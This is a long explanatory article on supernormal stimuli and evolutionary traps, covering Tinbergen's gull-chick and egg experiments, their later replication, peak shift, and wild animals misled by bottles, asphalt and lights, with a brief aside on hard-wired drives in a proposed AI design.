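# Supernormal stimuli and innate drives that misfire in new environments

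## Innate drives and the cues that trigger them

A newly hatched herring gull pecks at a red spot near the tip of its parent's bill, and the parent responds by bringing up food. In experiments that the Dutch biologist Niko Tinbergen and his colleague A. C. Perdeck published in 1950, chicks pecked more at a thin red stick with three white bands painted near the end than at a lifelike model of a gull's head. Biologists call the stick a supernormal stimulus, an object that triggers a response more strongly than the natural object the response evolved for.

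The chick's pecking comes from a drive, an inborn tendency to seek or avoid something, in this case food. Drives respond to cues, which are features an animal can detect, such as a red patch, a round shape or a sweet taste. In a gull's nest, the red patch in front of a chick nearly always belongs to a parent, so a chick that pecks at it eats. In the experiment, the red patch is on a stick, and the chick gets nothing. The drive misfires, meaning that it works as built but no longer does the job that selection, or a designer, built it to do. Hunger, sexual desire and fear of heights are also drives, and people have changed their own surroundings far more than any experimenter has changed a gull's.

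### Why selection builds drives around cues

Natural selection favours traits that raise fitness, which is an organism's success in leaving descendants, or copies of its genes, in later generations. An animal that helps its sister raise young also passes on copies of its own genes, because the two share many of them. No animal works out which of its possible actions would lead to the most descendants, although in theory the ideal animal would do so and take that action.

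Animals cannot choose acts by observing their effect on fitness, according to the psychologist Leda Cosmides and the anthropologist John Tooby, two founders of evolutionary psychology. Tooby and Cosmides (1990) point out in *The Past Explains the Present* that fitness is a long-run result of present acts, so nobody can observe it at the moment of acting. Animals cannot learn it by trial and error either, because the tendency of one act to leave more descendants than another emerges only over many generations, according to Cosmides and Tooby (1994), in *Origins of domain specificity*, and an animal sees one lifetime. It also lacks a general signal of success to learn from. An animal would benefit from learning to avoid sex with its kin, but if it generalised the lesson and stopped helping them as well, it would reduce its fitness.

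Selection can do something cruder, such as make animals like sweet things. Suppose a few individuals in a population of fruit-eaters happen to be born with a slightly stronger liking for sweetness. Sweet fruit is usually ripe and full of energy, so these individuals eat better and leave more young. The young inherit the liking, and after enough generations nearly every animal has it, though none has ever had a mental representation of energy, let alone of descendants. Sweetness has become a proxy, which is something an animal pursues, or an engineer measures, in place of what matters because the two usually go together. The same feature can be both a cue, because it triggers a drive, and a proxy, because it stands in for something else.

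According to Tooby and Cosmides, a useful cue is one that an animal can reliably detect and that reliably predicts something hidden that determines which action is best. Darkness is easy to detect, and it predicts that a traveller will not spot an ambush in time. Some cues are surprisingly specific. Rats will eat an unfamiliar food if they smelled it on another rat's mouth, but not if they smelled it elsewhere on that rat's body.

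### Sign stimuli and fixed action patterns

Ethologists, biologists who study animal behaviour and its evolution, had worked out much of this by experiment in the 1930s and 1940s. Tinbergen (1948), in *Social Releasers and the Experimental Method Required for Their Study*, reviewed the results and gave two terms that became standard. Innate behaviour responds to only a few parts of a situation, which Tinbergen called sign stimuli. Each reaction has its own sign stimuli and depends on its own mechanism in the nervous system, the innate releasing mechanism.

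The evidence came largely from experiments with dummies. A male three-spined stickleback, a small fish, develops a red belly in spring and attacks other males that enter its territory. Tinbergen placed models in more than 20 territories and found that the males attacked crude models with red bellies much more fiercely than even realistic models without red. The English ornithologist David Lack similarly found that robins attacked a tuft of red breast feathers but ignored a stuffed young robin whose breast was still brown.

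Male grayling butterflies pursue passing females, and in Tinbergen's tests they chased paper butterflies of every colour with equal vigour. Graylings can see colour, since they strongly prefer yellow and blue when feeding, but the pursuit reaction does not depend on it.

The pursuit reaction responds to darkness, fluttering and nearness, and their effects add up. A white model that glided past drew few chases, and painting it dark increased the chases as much as making it flutter did. Tinbergen compared the process to several stimuli pouring into a reservoir, where only the level matters. This helps explain how a painted stick could draw a stronger response than a parent, because a mechanism that only adds cannot flag a total as higher than any real butterfly or bill could produce.

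The biology textbook chapter Macmillan's *Ethologists focused on the behavior of animals in their natural environment* explains the simplicity of sign stimuli by proposing that genes are unlikely to be able to program recognition of a complex stimulus. This is a plausible guess more than a finding. Sign stimuli are also not always as simple as a single colour. Red on a stickleback's back works much less well than red on its belly, so the fish responds to the arrangement as well as the colour. Learning can also sharpen an inborn cue. Tinbergen describes a male cichlid fish, reared in isolation, that would court a silvery ball, whereas males with normal experience never courted any model, however accurate. The isolated male fought the same dummies as the others did, so experience had refined courtship but not fighting.

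The response can be as stereotyped as the trigger. A greylag goose that sees an egg outside her nest stretches out her neck and rolls the egg back with the underside of her bill, and she finishes the movement even if someone takes the egg away halfway through. Ethologists named such a sequence a fixed action pattern, but "fixed" is too strong. Later studies found a fair amount of variation, and Tinbergen already held that most reactions of this type come in degrees.

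### Fixed behaviour and fixed goals

People rarely behave like the goose. A hungry person can walk to a shop, bake a cake or telephone for a delivery, and none of these behaviours is inborn. The inborn part is closer to a goal, and a fixed goal pursued flexibly can go wrong in ways that a fixed behaviour cannot. The goose's behaviour misfires when something egg-like happens to turn up near her nest, but a person who likes sweetness can produce the trigger by planting sugar cane, refining it and putting the sugar in bread.

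An animal that plans flexibly still depends on cues. It needs some way to recognise that it has reached its goal, and since it cannot observe fitness, it has to use cues that went with fitness in the past. The biologist Richard Alexander and the anthropologist Paul Turke thought that planning largely frees people from these cues, because human consciousness builds scenarios of what might happen and is general enough to make modern human behaviour track fitness. Tooby and Cosmides agree that planning lets people survive in a much wider range of places. But better planning also gives people better access to the cues. As their technical skill grows, they learn to make things that concentrate a cue without the benefit it used to signal. Saccharin tastes like food but provides no nourishment, and films and novels supply what feels like news about acquaintances who do not exist.

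Tooby and Cosmides also argue that an all-purpose fitness maximiser is impossible in principle. Any decision rule needs cues, and a cue is informative only where it goes with one outcome more than another. Across all possible environments, any cue would go with any outcome equally often. For a rule meant to work in all of them, cues would therefore carry no information, and the rule would have to act at random. This argument is sound, but it doesn't rule out a device that tracks fitness only in the environments people actually meet. Most of the case against a fitness maximiser rests on the more modest point that nobody can see fitness at the moment of choosing.

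### Executing adaptations and maximising fitness

An adaptation is a trait that selection shaped because it solved a recurring problem. In *The Psychological Foundations of Culture*, Tooby and Cosmides (1992) describe organisms as "adaptation-executers" rather than "fitness-maximizers". They give the example of a woman called Susan who salts her eggs. A researcher who assumes people maximise fitness would ask how the salt increases Susan's fitness. Tooby and Cosmides would ask what mechanism makes people like salt, and how that mechanism fitted the body's needs and the supply of salt when it evolved.

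One could describe an animal as maximising fitness by executing adaptations, just as a chess program maximises its chances of winning by executing instructions. In a stable environment, "maximises fitness" and "executes adaptations" may predict the same behaviour, but their predictions differ when the environment changes. LessWrong's *Adaptation Executors* gives the example of people whose diet has too many calories and too few vitamins. If taste tracked fitness, they would begin to find lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers distasteful. They do not, because calories were scarce when human taste evolved.

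Birth rates also suggest that people don't generally try to maximise their fitness. The Hutterites, a religious community in North America, averaged more than ten children per family for years, and Tooby and Cosmides remark that hardly anyone else showed an interest in how they did it. A population of fitness maximisers would have tried to learn from them. According to the 1992 chapter, a goal such as "maximize your fitness" is probably impossible to build into any computational system. That looks too strong, since a person who has read some biology can explicitly adopt the goal. The evidence supports the weaker claim that very few people feel any desire to pursue it.

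### Ancestral conditions and design range

Symons (1990) insists in *Adaptiveness and Adaptation* that calling a trait an adaptation makes a claim about the past. That claim concerns the trait's ancestral conditions, the range of surroundings in which selection shaped it. Tooby and Cosmides treat these conditions as a statistical composite of all the features of past environments that affected how well the trait worked, weighted by how often ancestors met them and how much they mattered for fitness. The composite is not a particular place, such as the African savannah. It differs from trait to trait, so the eye and language have different ancestral conditions.

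Incest avoidance is an innate drive that depends on an indirect cue. Children of close relatives have a higher risk of inherited disease, but people cannot detect shared genes directly. Instead, they seem to judge kinship by how long they lived in close contact with someone during the first years of life, and this familiarity dampens later sexual interest. The cue was reliable among hunter-gatherers because children who grew up together were commonly siblings. In the kibbutzim, communal settlements in Israel, unrelated children grew up together in small groups and showed little sexual interest in one another as adults. The cue also fails when siblings grow up apart, because they never receive it.

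In engineering terms, the kibbutz lay outside the mechanism's design range. The design range of a drive or cue is the set of situations in which selection, or a designer, has in effect tested it. For an evolved drive, this is roughly its ancestral conditions. The range is limited in the strength of stimuli as well as their kind. If no ancestor ever met a bill beyond a certain redness or thinness, selection had no chance to shape how a chick responds to one. The chick may ignore such a bill or peck harder at it, and only an experiment can show which.

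A drive does not necessarily misfire in a new environment. The human population grew from about five million to five billion in the ten thousand years before Tooby and Cosmides wrote, which seems to suggest that human instincts still worked well. They reply that better food production and medicine could explain all of that growth and hide any number of failures elsewhere. This seems fair, but it does not show that drives misfired either, and they accept that each case has to be examined separately.

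### Three kinds of misfire

The cases fall into three kinds, according to what has gone wrong between the cue and the benefit.

- Exaggeration: the cue is stronger than in any natural instance. The gull chick's banded stick is an example.
- Substitution: the cue is present and the thing it stood for is absent, as when saccharine tastes sweet and provides no energy.
- Broken link: the drive reaches its natural object, but something blocks the usual later benefit. A couple who use contraception have real sex with a real partner, and no child follows.

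Exaggeration and substitution can overlap. The stick is redder and thinner than a bill, which makes it an exaggeration, and it holds no food, which makes it a substitution too. The kibbutz is a substitution without exaggeration, because the children shared a real and ordinary childhood but were not related.

Whether a drive has misfired is also a separate question from whether the outcome is bad for anyone. Cosmides and Tooby define the function of an evolved mechanism strictly as whatever it contributed to its own spread in ancestral environments, regardless of whether it makes people happy. Sexual jealousy, for example, may serve its evolved function and make everyone miserable. Contraception suits the couple very well even though it defeats the evolved function of sexual desire.

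Some AI designers propose to give machines fixed drives of the same kind. In 2022 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, proposed a design with a built-in "intrinsic cost", a part that scores how bad the machine's present state is, much as pain or hunger does in an animal. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) describes this part as "hard-wired and immutable", and a slide by LeCun (2022) lists "hard-wired drives and behaviors" under it. Most of the machine's behavior would not be fixed, however. It would predict the results of different actions and choose those with the lowest expected cost, so it would resemble the person who refines sugar, not the goose. Its designers would have to define the cost in terms of things the machine can detect, and its design range would be the situations in which they thought to test it.

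## Tinbergen's experiments with fake beaks and eggs

Tinbergen studied gull chicks mostly with painted cardboard models. An experimenter held a flat model of a gull's head in front of a newly hatched chick, counted the pecks for a fixed time, and then did the same with a model that differed in some feature. Naturalists already knew that chicks peck at red things, including cherries and red rubber soles. In 1937 the German ornithologist Friedrich Goethe had shown chicks two stuffed heads, one with its natural red patch and one with the patch painted yellow. Tinbergen reported that two chicks from the nest pecked 66 times at the red patch and 26 times at the other head, and he suggested trying other colours and positions.

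Red can attract young gulls even after they learn to fly. In *Zilvermeeuwennieuws* ("herring gull news"), Tinbergen (1955) printed a letter from a ten-year-old English girl whose family had met a tame young gull on a coastal walk. Her little sister had a very red scab on her knee, and the gull stepped forward and pecked it hard.

### Red spots and black spots

Tinbergen published the first results with cardboard heads in 1948 in *De Levende Natuur*, a Dutch natural history magazine. The models had yellow bills with patches that varied in colour and position. In the original data, chicks pecked more at a black patch than at a red one, although biologists often cite the experiment as showing that chicks prefer red.

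The discrepancy was discovered because Tinbergen left some data sheets and models behind when he moved from Leiden to Oxford. They ended up with the Leiden biologist Carel ten Cate, according to a blog post by Machteld, a former doctoral student of his. In his essay *Niko Tinbergen and the red patch on the herring gull's beak* (2009), ten Cate compared the sheets with what Tinbergen later wrote. Over the years, the published accounts differed increasingly from the data, including on when and how the experiment took place and on its results.

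According to the photo blog *Life in Newburgh on Ythan*, Tinbergen attributed the black result in 1949 to a mistake in his method. He had shown the chicks the red patch much more often than any other, and he thought they had got used to it and stopped pecking. He then compared red and black directly, showing each equally often, and the chicks preferred red. He used this result to calculate a correction factor, which he applied to the original counts. He was open about the correction at first, but his books of 1951 and 1953 did not mention it. The blog says he also came to describe an experiment he never carried out, in which he had shown all the models equally often.

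Some of ten Cate's students suggested doing it for him. In *Tinbergen revisited*, ten Cate, Bruins and colleagues (2009) made replicas of the models and ran both versions of the experiment. When they showed the red patch more often than the others, as Tinbergen had done, red was not the chicks' favourite, and their interest in it fell disproportionately. When they showed all the models equally often, red was the favourite and the ranking of the other models stayed the same.

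So Tinbergen was right about both the gulls and his own mistake, but it was still bad practice to adjust the data towards the result he expected and then stop telling readers about the adjustment. Ten Cate discusses the episode partly as a case of expectancy bias, in which a researcher's expectations influence the results.

### Which features of the red rod matter

Tinbergen and Perdeck also varied the shape of the bill. Herring gull chicks pecked more at a long, narrow bill than at a normal one, and most at the thin red rod with three white bands. Their 1950 paper did not test the difference statistically, but *Pecking Response in Lesser Black-backed Gull Chicks Larus fuscus* (Ross-Smith, 2009) did so with a closely related species on Flat Holm, an island in the Bristol Channel.

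Ross-Smith hatched chicks in an incubator, so they had never seen a parent, and compared the rod with a cardboard head in three experiments. In one, 31 chicks averaged 21.7 pecks at the rod in 30 seconds and 17.1 at the head. In another, 22 chicks averaged 20.9 and 10.4. In the third, another 22 chicks averaged 22.0 and 20.1, a difference that could be due to chance. Chicks do seem to peck more at the rod, but with the same two models they pecked it anywhere from slightly more to twice as often as the head.

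Ross-Smith then added the rod's features to the cardboard head one at a time. The plain head drew 10.4 pecks. Making the bill as thin as the rod gave 10.5 and doubling its length gave 11.1, so neither made much difference. Swapping the colours, to give a red bill with a yellow spot, raised the count to 13.9, and painting three white stripes over the spot raised it to 17.1. In a separate test, ten chicks could choose between a plain strip of red card and one with three white stripes near the end. They pecked the striped strip about 14 to 16 times and the plain one one to three times.

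The white stripes accounted for most of the rod's effect, and no gull has white stripes on its bill, so it is misleading to describe the rod simply as a redder, thinner bill. Tinbergen and Perdeck thought the stripes worked by adding contrast. If they were right, the rod mainly exaggerates contrast.

The gains from the four features add up to about 10.9 pecks, very close to the 10.5 by which the whole rod outscored the plain head. This fits the additive rule that Tinbergen had found in grayling butterflies. Ross-Smith's next experiment, which used models with three of the four features, does not fit the rule. A long, thin, red bill without stripes drew 14.1 pecks, well below the plain head's 20.1. Ross-Smith suggests that chicks reach a ceiling once a model has enough of the rod's features. That might explain why several models scored about as well as the rod, but not why a plain head with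 none of the features also did. The additive rule is probably only a rough guide.

### Why chicks peck at the rod

Tinbergen and Perdeck proposed that a chick crouching under its parent sees the bill from below, where it looks narrow and the red spot looks stretched. The rod would then be an exaggerated version of a familiar view. Ross-Smith tested this with a cardboard head drawn as seen from below. If the proposal were right, this head should have received more pecks than the side view and fewer than the rod. It received 16.2, no more than the side view. The chicks did aim better at it, though, missing the red spot less often.

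Another possibility is that the rod resembles food. Gull parents feed young chicks more soft food than they eat themselves, especially worms and small fish, and many worms are thin, reddish and ringed. When Ross-Smith offered chicks food items, they tended to choose those with the rod's stripes, colour or thinness. In 1981, Michael Conover and D. E. Miller found that chicks peeped at models of heads but were nearly silent in front of rods, even while pecking at them vigorously. Conover and Miller concluded that the chicks treated the head as a parent and the rod as something to eat.

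If the food theory is right, this famous supernormal stimulus may resemble a worm more than an exaggerated parent. The drive would still misfire, but the experiment would be weaker evidence that exaggerating a cue strengthens the response. Ross-Smith could not rule out that the preference is a by-product of how a chick's nervous system works and has no function.

### What the red spot does between parents

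Adult gulls also respond to the red spot. Its colour comes from carotenoids, pigments that animals have to get from food, and in yellow-legged gulls it reflects the bird's physical condition. In *Families on the spot*, Morales, Alonso-Álvarez and colleagues (2009) caught one parent at each of 72 nests on a Spanish island and used nail polish to change the size of some birds' spots. They enlarged the spot on 22 birds to 260 square millimetres, the largest area found in the colony, and reduced it on 23 others to 78 square millimetres, the smallest. The remaining birds kept their natural spot size.

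Two days after the eggs hatched, the researchers watched each pair for five hours. Mates of birds with enlarged spots fed the chicks about twice as often as mates in the other groups. Their feeding rate stayed about the same however often the chicks pecked at them, whereas mates of birds with reduced spots fed more when the chicks pecked more. A gull apparently works harder for the chicks of a partner that looks healthy. Here the partner looked healthier only because of nail polish. The painted spot was still within the natural range, so this is a case of substitution rather than exaggeration.

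The chicks did not peck more at parents with enlarged spots. This is weak evidence that spot size doesn't matter to them, since they pecked each parent only a few times in five hours. *Begging response of gull chicks to the red spot*, which used dummy heads, found that natural differences in spot size strongly affected how much chicks begged.

### Oversized eggs

Adult birds also respond to exaggerated eggs. In *The Study of Instinct* (1951), Tinbergen described an oystercatcher, a black-and-white shorebird, that tried to sit on a giant model egg rather than its own egg or a herring gull's. Oystercatchers also preferred a clutch of five eggs to their usual three.

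The volleyball-sized egg in some popular retellings is best treated as a storyteller's comparison, not a measurement. A volleyball is about 21 centimetres across, three times the length of a herring gull's egg. Tinbergen was much less specific in his 1948 review, writing that gulls will try to incubate many rounded objects and that the size can vary "within very wide limits".

Gerard Baerends, a former student of Tinbergen's, studied egg recognition far more thoroughly. In the 1950s and 1960s he and his students took about two hundred decorated fake eggs to a gull colony on the Dutch island of Terschelling, along with glass eggs, square eggs and giant ones. They replaced real eggs with these and watched how the gulls responded. According to the University of Groningen's museum page *Baerends' eggs*, gulls would not retrieve a flat egg from beside the nest and did not care for square ones,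 but would go to great lengths to retrieve a big egg with rounded corners.

In work that Baerends published with Rudolf Drent in 1982, gulls preferred green eggs to brown ones and speckled eggs to plain ones. Size mattered a great deal, but a gull could prefer a smaller egg if its colour and speckling were better. Ross-Smith's review cites work by Baerends and lists herring gulls among the birds with supernormal responses to particular egg colours as well as sizes. The museum page also states that the gulls were indifferent to colour and not much interested in the dots, which oversimplifies the results.

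### Generalisation and peak shift

An animal that responds to one stimulus will usually also respond to similar ones, but less strongly the more they differ. This is called generalisation, and a graph of how the response weakens is a generalisation gradient. If an animal had only one gradient, centred on the natural stimulus, it would respond most to that stimulus. But animals also have to learn which stimuli not to respond to, and this creates a second gradient that counteracts the first.

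Suppose an animal gets food for pecking at objects with a redness of 6, on an arbitrary scale, and nothing for pecking at objects with a redness of 4. Say its tendency to peck peaks at 100 at redness 6, its tendency to hold back peaks at 60 at redness 4, and both follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 2. The net response at redness x is the tendency to peck minus the tendency to hold back, or 100 × exp(−(x − 6)²/8) − 60 × exp(−(x − 4)²/8).

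| Redness | Tendency to peck | Tendency to hold back | Net response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 61 | 60 | 1 |
| 5 | 88 | 53 | 35 |
| 6 | 100 | 36 | 64 |
| 7 | 88 | 19 | 69 |
| 8 | 61 | 8 | 53 |

The animal responds most at redness 7, which it has never seen. Redness 7 is slightly less like the rewarded object than redness 6 is, but much less like the unrewarded one. Psychologists call this peak shift. In 1959, H. M. Hanson rewarded pigeons for pecking at a light with a wavelength of 550 nanometres, but not at slightly longer wavelengths. They later pecked most at about 540 nanometres, which is further from the unrewarded wavelengths than 550 is.

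Subtracting one gradient from another explains where the peak moves but not how high it is. In the table, the shifted peak is lower than the 100 the animal would have reached without unrewarded objects, but Hanson's pigeons pecked more at their new peak than pigeons without such training pecked at 550. The model is a useful sketch of the mechanism, but real gradients may not combine by simple subtraction.

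The direction of the shift depends on where the wrong objects are. If there were another unrewarded object at redness 8, as strong as the one at 4, their effects would cancel out and the peak would return to 6. Peak shift therefore predicts a preference for exaggeration only when most of the objects an animal must avoid confusing with the right one lie on one side of it.

### Open-ended preferences

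In peak shift, the response keeps rising a little past the familiar stimulus and then falls. Other preferences, called open-ended, keep rising as far as anyone has tested them, or until the animal can no longer sense the difference. Male silver-washed fritillaries, a species of orange butterfly, respond to the flashing of a female's wings. In 1958 the German zoologist Dietrich Magnus found that they preferred a flicker much faster than any female could produce, up to about the fastest their eyes could resolve.

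Stefano Ghirlanda and Magnus Enquist (2003), in *A century of generalization*, reviewed many experiments and found that the shape of the generalization gradient depends on what the experimenter varies. When the stimulus changes in intensity, as when a sound gets louder, responses often keep rising past the training stimulus. A louder sound excites the sense organs more, so a response that depends on total excitation will rise with it. When the stimulus changes in kind, as when light changes wavelength, the gradient usually has a peak.

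At least one feature of the gull rod, its thickness, has an optimum. Ross-Smith tried rods from 1 to 12 millimetres thick. The thinnest drew 13.3 pecks, those of 3 and 4.5 millimetres drew about 18.6, and the thickest drew 15.7.

### Why selection leaves these preferences in place

Newly hatched chicks have had no training, so peak shift in the ordinary sense cannot explain what they do in their first hours. John Staddon (1975), in *A note on the evolutionary significance of "supernormal" stimuli*, argued that selection can have the same effect as training. If a bird's smallest eggs seldom hatch, birds that neglect them will waste less time and leave more young, so selection will favour a preference for larger eggs. If no egg ever exceeds a certain size, selection will not act against a preference for still larger ones. Selection then pushes the preference in only one direction, as training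 does for a pigeon that goes unrewarded only at longer wavelengths.

Selection can remove a tendency to sit on giant eggs only if that tendency affects fitness. Suppose every bill in a gull colony has a redness between 5 and 7 on some scale. One kind of chick pecks harder as redness rises to 7 and less hard beyond that, while another keeps pecking harder however red the object is. As long as no bill is redder than 7, both kinds peck in the same way, eat the same amount and leave the same number of descendants. Selection therefore cannot favour either kind because of this difference, even over a million years.

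Which kind of chick then becomes common depends on other things, such as chance or which nervous system is easier to build. A rule like "the redder the better" may well need a simpler nervous system than one with an upper limit. In 1993, Anthony Arak and Enquist evolved simple artificial neural networks to recognise certain patterns and found that the networks responded even more strongly to some patterns that had played no part in their evolution. Ross-Smith calls these hidden preferences, because nobody can see them until the right stimulus appears.

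This argument explains why a strange preference can survive, but it doesn't predict what the preference will be. Staddon's argument does predict a direction, but only where erring in one direction does more harm than erring in the other. Predicting a supernormal response in a new species requires knowing what mistakes its ancestors could make, and this is often hard to find out.

Selection can also begin to act once the new stimulus becomes part of an animal's life, as happens to wild animals in changed habitats, and it sometimes favours the stimulus. If female birds already prefer tails longer than any male has, a male born with a slightly longer tail will attract more mates, and tails will lengthen over the generations. When the Swedish biologist Malte Andersson glued extra feathers to the tails of male long-tailed widowbirds in 1982, more females nested in their territories. Male least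 auklets, which are small seabirds, have no crest, but females prefer males with an artificial crest like those of related species.

### How general the effect is

Ross-Smith's review has examples of supernormal responses to sights, sounds and smells in birds, fish, frogs, moths, crickets and people, so these responses are clearly not peculiar to gulls. The examples do not show what proportion of cues would have this effect if someone exaggerated them, however, because biologists are more likely to publish a report of a bird that prefers a giant egg than of one that ignores it.

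Results vary even among gulls and their relatives. In 1959 the American biologist Jack Hailman copied Tinbergen's method with laughing gulls in North Carolina. His paper, *Pecking of Laughing Gull Chicks at Models of the Parental Head*, reports that nine chicks averaged 20.7 pecks a minute at a long, thin bill and 26.8 at a normal one. The difference could be chance, but the chicks showed no sign of the preference that herring gulls had shown. Black-headed gull chicks did not prefer the long, thin bill either. Arctic terns have plain red bills in the breeding season, yet *The Pecking Response of Young Arctic Terns Sterna macrura* (Quine and Cullen, 1964) found that chicks pecked more at a red bill with a black tip, which adults have only in winter.

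Learning can also weaken an inborn preference. Ross-Smith found that gull chicks quickly adjusted their pecking with experience, which probably helps them recognise their own parents. The chicks in the rod experiments were mostly a day or two old and had never been fed from a real bill. A chick that its parents had fed for a week might be harder to fool, although the young gull that pecked the girl's knee was apparently still fooled.

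### Finding a supernormal stimulus by search

Tinbergen and Perdeck found their rod by making and testing physical models. A computer can search much faster if it has a good model of the system it is meant to excite. Pouya Bashivan, Kohitij Kar and James DiCarlo (2019) did this with macaques in *Neural population control via deep image synthesis*. They recorded from V4, a region in the middle of the brain's visual system, while the animals looked at pictures. They then used the recordings to fit an artificial neural network that predicted how strongly each recording site would respond to an image.

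The researchers then used the network to create images with higher predicted responses. Starting from an image, the computer calculated how a small change to each pixel would alter the predicted response, changed all the pixels slightly to increase it, and repeated this many times. The resulting images looked like abstract textures. When the monkeys saw them, many of the sites responded more strongly than they had to any of the natural pictures.

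No monkey had ever needed a neuron that stayed within its usual range when faced with such a texture, which fits the argument about selection. The experiment also shows that a search can find an extreme stimulus without anyone guessing what it would look like. A planner that looks for low-cost states searches in the same general way. But a strongly firing neuron in V4 is not a drive, and the experiment did not test whether the monkeys liked the images or would make any effort to see them again.

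## Wild animals misled by changed habitats

Wild animals also encounter supernormal stimuli that were not designed to fool them. Gwynne and Rentz (1983) reported in *Beetles on the Bottle* that male Australian jewel beetles were trying to mate with beer bottles. The two entomologists had found the beetles at Dongara, Western Australia, in September 1981. According to Australian Geographic's *Australia’s beer-loving jewel beetle*, the species is golden-brown and about four centimetres long, and the males fly a metre or two above the ground looking for the large, flightless females.

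Gwynne and Rentz set out more bottles, and two attracted beetles within half an hour. Six males mounted the bottles, and all of them stayed until the researchers pulled them off. One held on while ants bit its genitals. The bottles had been dry for a long time, according to WGBH's *The love that dared not speak its name* (2013), so the beetles were not attracted by beer.

Males recognise a female by her size, red-brown colour and bumpy surface, and the bottles were brown with a band of small bumps near the base. Gwynne and Rentz suggested that the colour and the reflections from the bumps attracted the beetles, but setting out more of the same bottles could not show which feature mattered. Robertson and Blumstein (2019), in *How to disarm an evolutionary trap*, write that the males ignored fertile females nearby, but we cannot tell from six males on bottles how many matings the population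 lost.

### Mayflies on asphalt

The evidence on mayflies is much better. Young mayflies live in water, and the adults live just long enough to mate in a swarm and lay eggs on the water's surface. Biologists near Budapest had seen them lay eggs every year on a dry asphalt road beside a mountain creek. Kriska, Horváth and Andrikovics (1998), in *Why do mayflies lay their eggs en masse on dry asphalt roads?*, suspected that the cue was polarised light. Light waves vibrate at right angles to their direction of travel. In unpolarised light they vibrate in all such directions equally, but light reflected off flat water vibrates mainly horizontally, and many water insects use this to find water.

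The researchers laid large sheets of different materials on the road and repeatedly counted the mayflies that landed on a ten-centimetre square of each sheet in 30 seconds. In 14 counts on one evening, they recorded 530 landings on shiny black plastic, ten on shiny white plastic and four on aluminium foil. The white plastic and the foil were by far the brightest, so the mayflies were not simply flying towards light. Darkness alone does not explain the landings either. On another evening, a second species landed 241 times on the black plastic and once on a matt black cloth that was about as dark.

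A third evening's counts included a surface that polarised light weakly.

| Surface | Degree of polarisation | Landings in ten counts |
|---|---|---|
| Shiny black plastic | 55% | 217 |
| Slightly shiny black cloth | 15% | 38 |
| Matt white cloth | 3% | 3 |

Light reflected from dry asphalt was about 31 per cent polarized, and light from wet asphalt about 51 per cent. When the researchers held the black plastic upright, so that the light it reflected was no longer horizontally polarized, the mayflies ignored it. When they kept it level and moved it slowly, the swarm followed. After swarming, the mayflies rested about equally on all the materials, so horizontally polarized light seems to control reproduction and not landing in general.

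Each female lays a packet of 6,000 to 9,000 eggs, and on asphalt they all die. The experiment identified the cue convincingly, but none of the test surfaces was water, so it did not directly show that mayflies prefer a road to a creek, though they may well. The road's polarisation was steadier than the creek's, which ripples and shade made patchy, and the road lay under open sky, which mayflies need for mating. The road is probably a case of both exaggeration and substitution.

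### Turtle hatchlings and seabirds

Sea turtles hatch at night and crawl towards the light of the open horizon, which on a natural beach leads them to the sea. Lamps on buildings can lead them inland. According to Robertson and Blumstein, predators or human activity kill some of these hatchlings, and others die of exhaustion or dehydration. Adult females avoid lamp-lit beaches when they come ashore to lay eggs.

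Some seabirds eat plastic, and *Evolution of the polycrisis* gives them as an example of animals that cannot distinguish the cues of plastic from those of plankton. A bird that cannot tell plastic from food may still eat mostly food if food is more common, whereas one that prefers plastic will seek it out even when food is plentiful.

### The theory of evolutionary traps

In *Ecological and evolutionary traps*, Schlaepfer, Runge and Sherman (2002) called these cases evolutionary traps. An evolutionary trap is a changed environment in which a once reliable cue leads animals to a harmful choice. If the choice is about where to live, biologists call it an ecological trap. The beetle's bottle would be an evolutionary trap but not an ecological one, because the beetle is choosing a mate.

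*A Framework for Understanding Ecological Traps and an Evaluation of Existing Evidence* (Robertson and Hutto, 2006) distinguishes severe traps, in which animals prefer the worse habitat, from equal-preference traps, in which they fail to tell it apart from the better one.

Whether animals prefer the bad habitat or merely fail to avoid it can decide whether a population survives. Suppose 100 pairs of birds choose between two equally large woods. In the good wood each pair raises three young that survive to breed, and in the bad wood only one. If the birds cannot tell the woods apart, about 50 pairs settle in each and they raise 200 young, enough to replace the parents. If 90 pairs prefer the bad wood, they raise 90 young and the other ten pairs raise 30, so the next generation has only 60 pairs. A simulation in *Evaluating the metapopulation consequences of ecological traps* (Hale, Treml and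 Swearer, 2015) found that traps do most damage when they are common, strongly attract animals, and greatly reduce survival or breeding.

Robertson and Hutto also write that a trap can arise when people make a poor habitat more attractive, make an attractive habitat worse, or do both at once. For example, a bird might choose a wood by its fresh green leaves, which normally signal plenty of insects later in the season. If foresters spray the wood with insecticide, the leaves stay green but the insects disappear. If the spray also makes the leaves glisten, the bird may prefer the sprayed wood to an unsprayed one.

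Introduced species can also create traps. Robertson and Blumstein call them a leading cause, citing *Ecological novelty and the emergence of evolutionary traps* (Robertson, Rehage and Sih, 2013).

### How strong the evidence is

To demonstrate a severe trap, a biologist has to show that animals prefer one option and that they survive or reproduce less well when they choose it. Robertson and Hutto found 45 papers that had been presented or cited as evidence of an ecological trap. Only eight had a reasonable measure of preference, and only five met all the criteria.

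Many of the other studies used population density to judge which habitats animals preferred. Density is a poor guide to preference, because dominant animals can drive weaker ones out of the places they all prefer. Five studies put out artificial nests and counted how many of them predators raided, but birds had not chosen those nest sites.

The mayflies were one of the three strongest cases. Dragonflies were another. They prefer pools of crude or waste oil even when suitable water is nearby, and die when they land. The third was the indigo bunting, an American songbird that likes forest edges. In clearings that researchers had cut to create extra edge, older males were more common and more likely to return the next year, but pairs raised fewer young, probably because edges also attract predators.

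Biologists had clearly been too quick to identify traps, although many of the studies that failed the test had other aims and were not necessarily wrong. Biologists also tend to study some animals more than others. In 2019 Robertson and Blumstein found 43 papers with clear evidence of a trap in species whose conservation status was known. About half of the trapped species were threatened, compared with 12 per cent of all birds and 20 per cent of mammals. Traps may endanger species, or biologists may look for traps in species that are already rare, and Robertson and Blumstein accept that their figures cannot settle which. Striking results are also more likely to be published, as with giant eggs, so the published cases are a poor guide to how often new environments mislead animals.

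### Escape by learning

Learning often doesn't stop animals from making harmful choices, and *Challenges of Learning to Escape Evolutionary Traps* (2019) explains why. Some traps kill the animal the first time, and others involve a choice it makes only once. A turtle hatchling that crawls the wrong way, for example, rarely gets another attempt.

Even an animal that survives may never see the result of its choice. A female frog usually leaves the pond after laying her eggs, so if the pond dries up and her tadpoles die, she has no reason to choose a deeper one next time. A mayfly that lays her eggs on a road doesn't see the result either. A male beetle that tries to mate with a bottle has a better chance of learning because he experiences the failure, but it would have to feel different to him from an ordinary unsuccessful mating.

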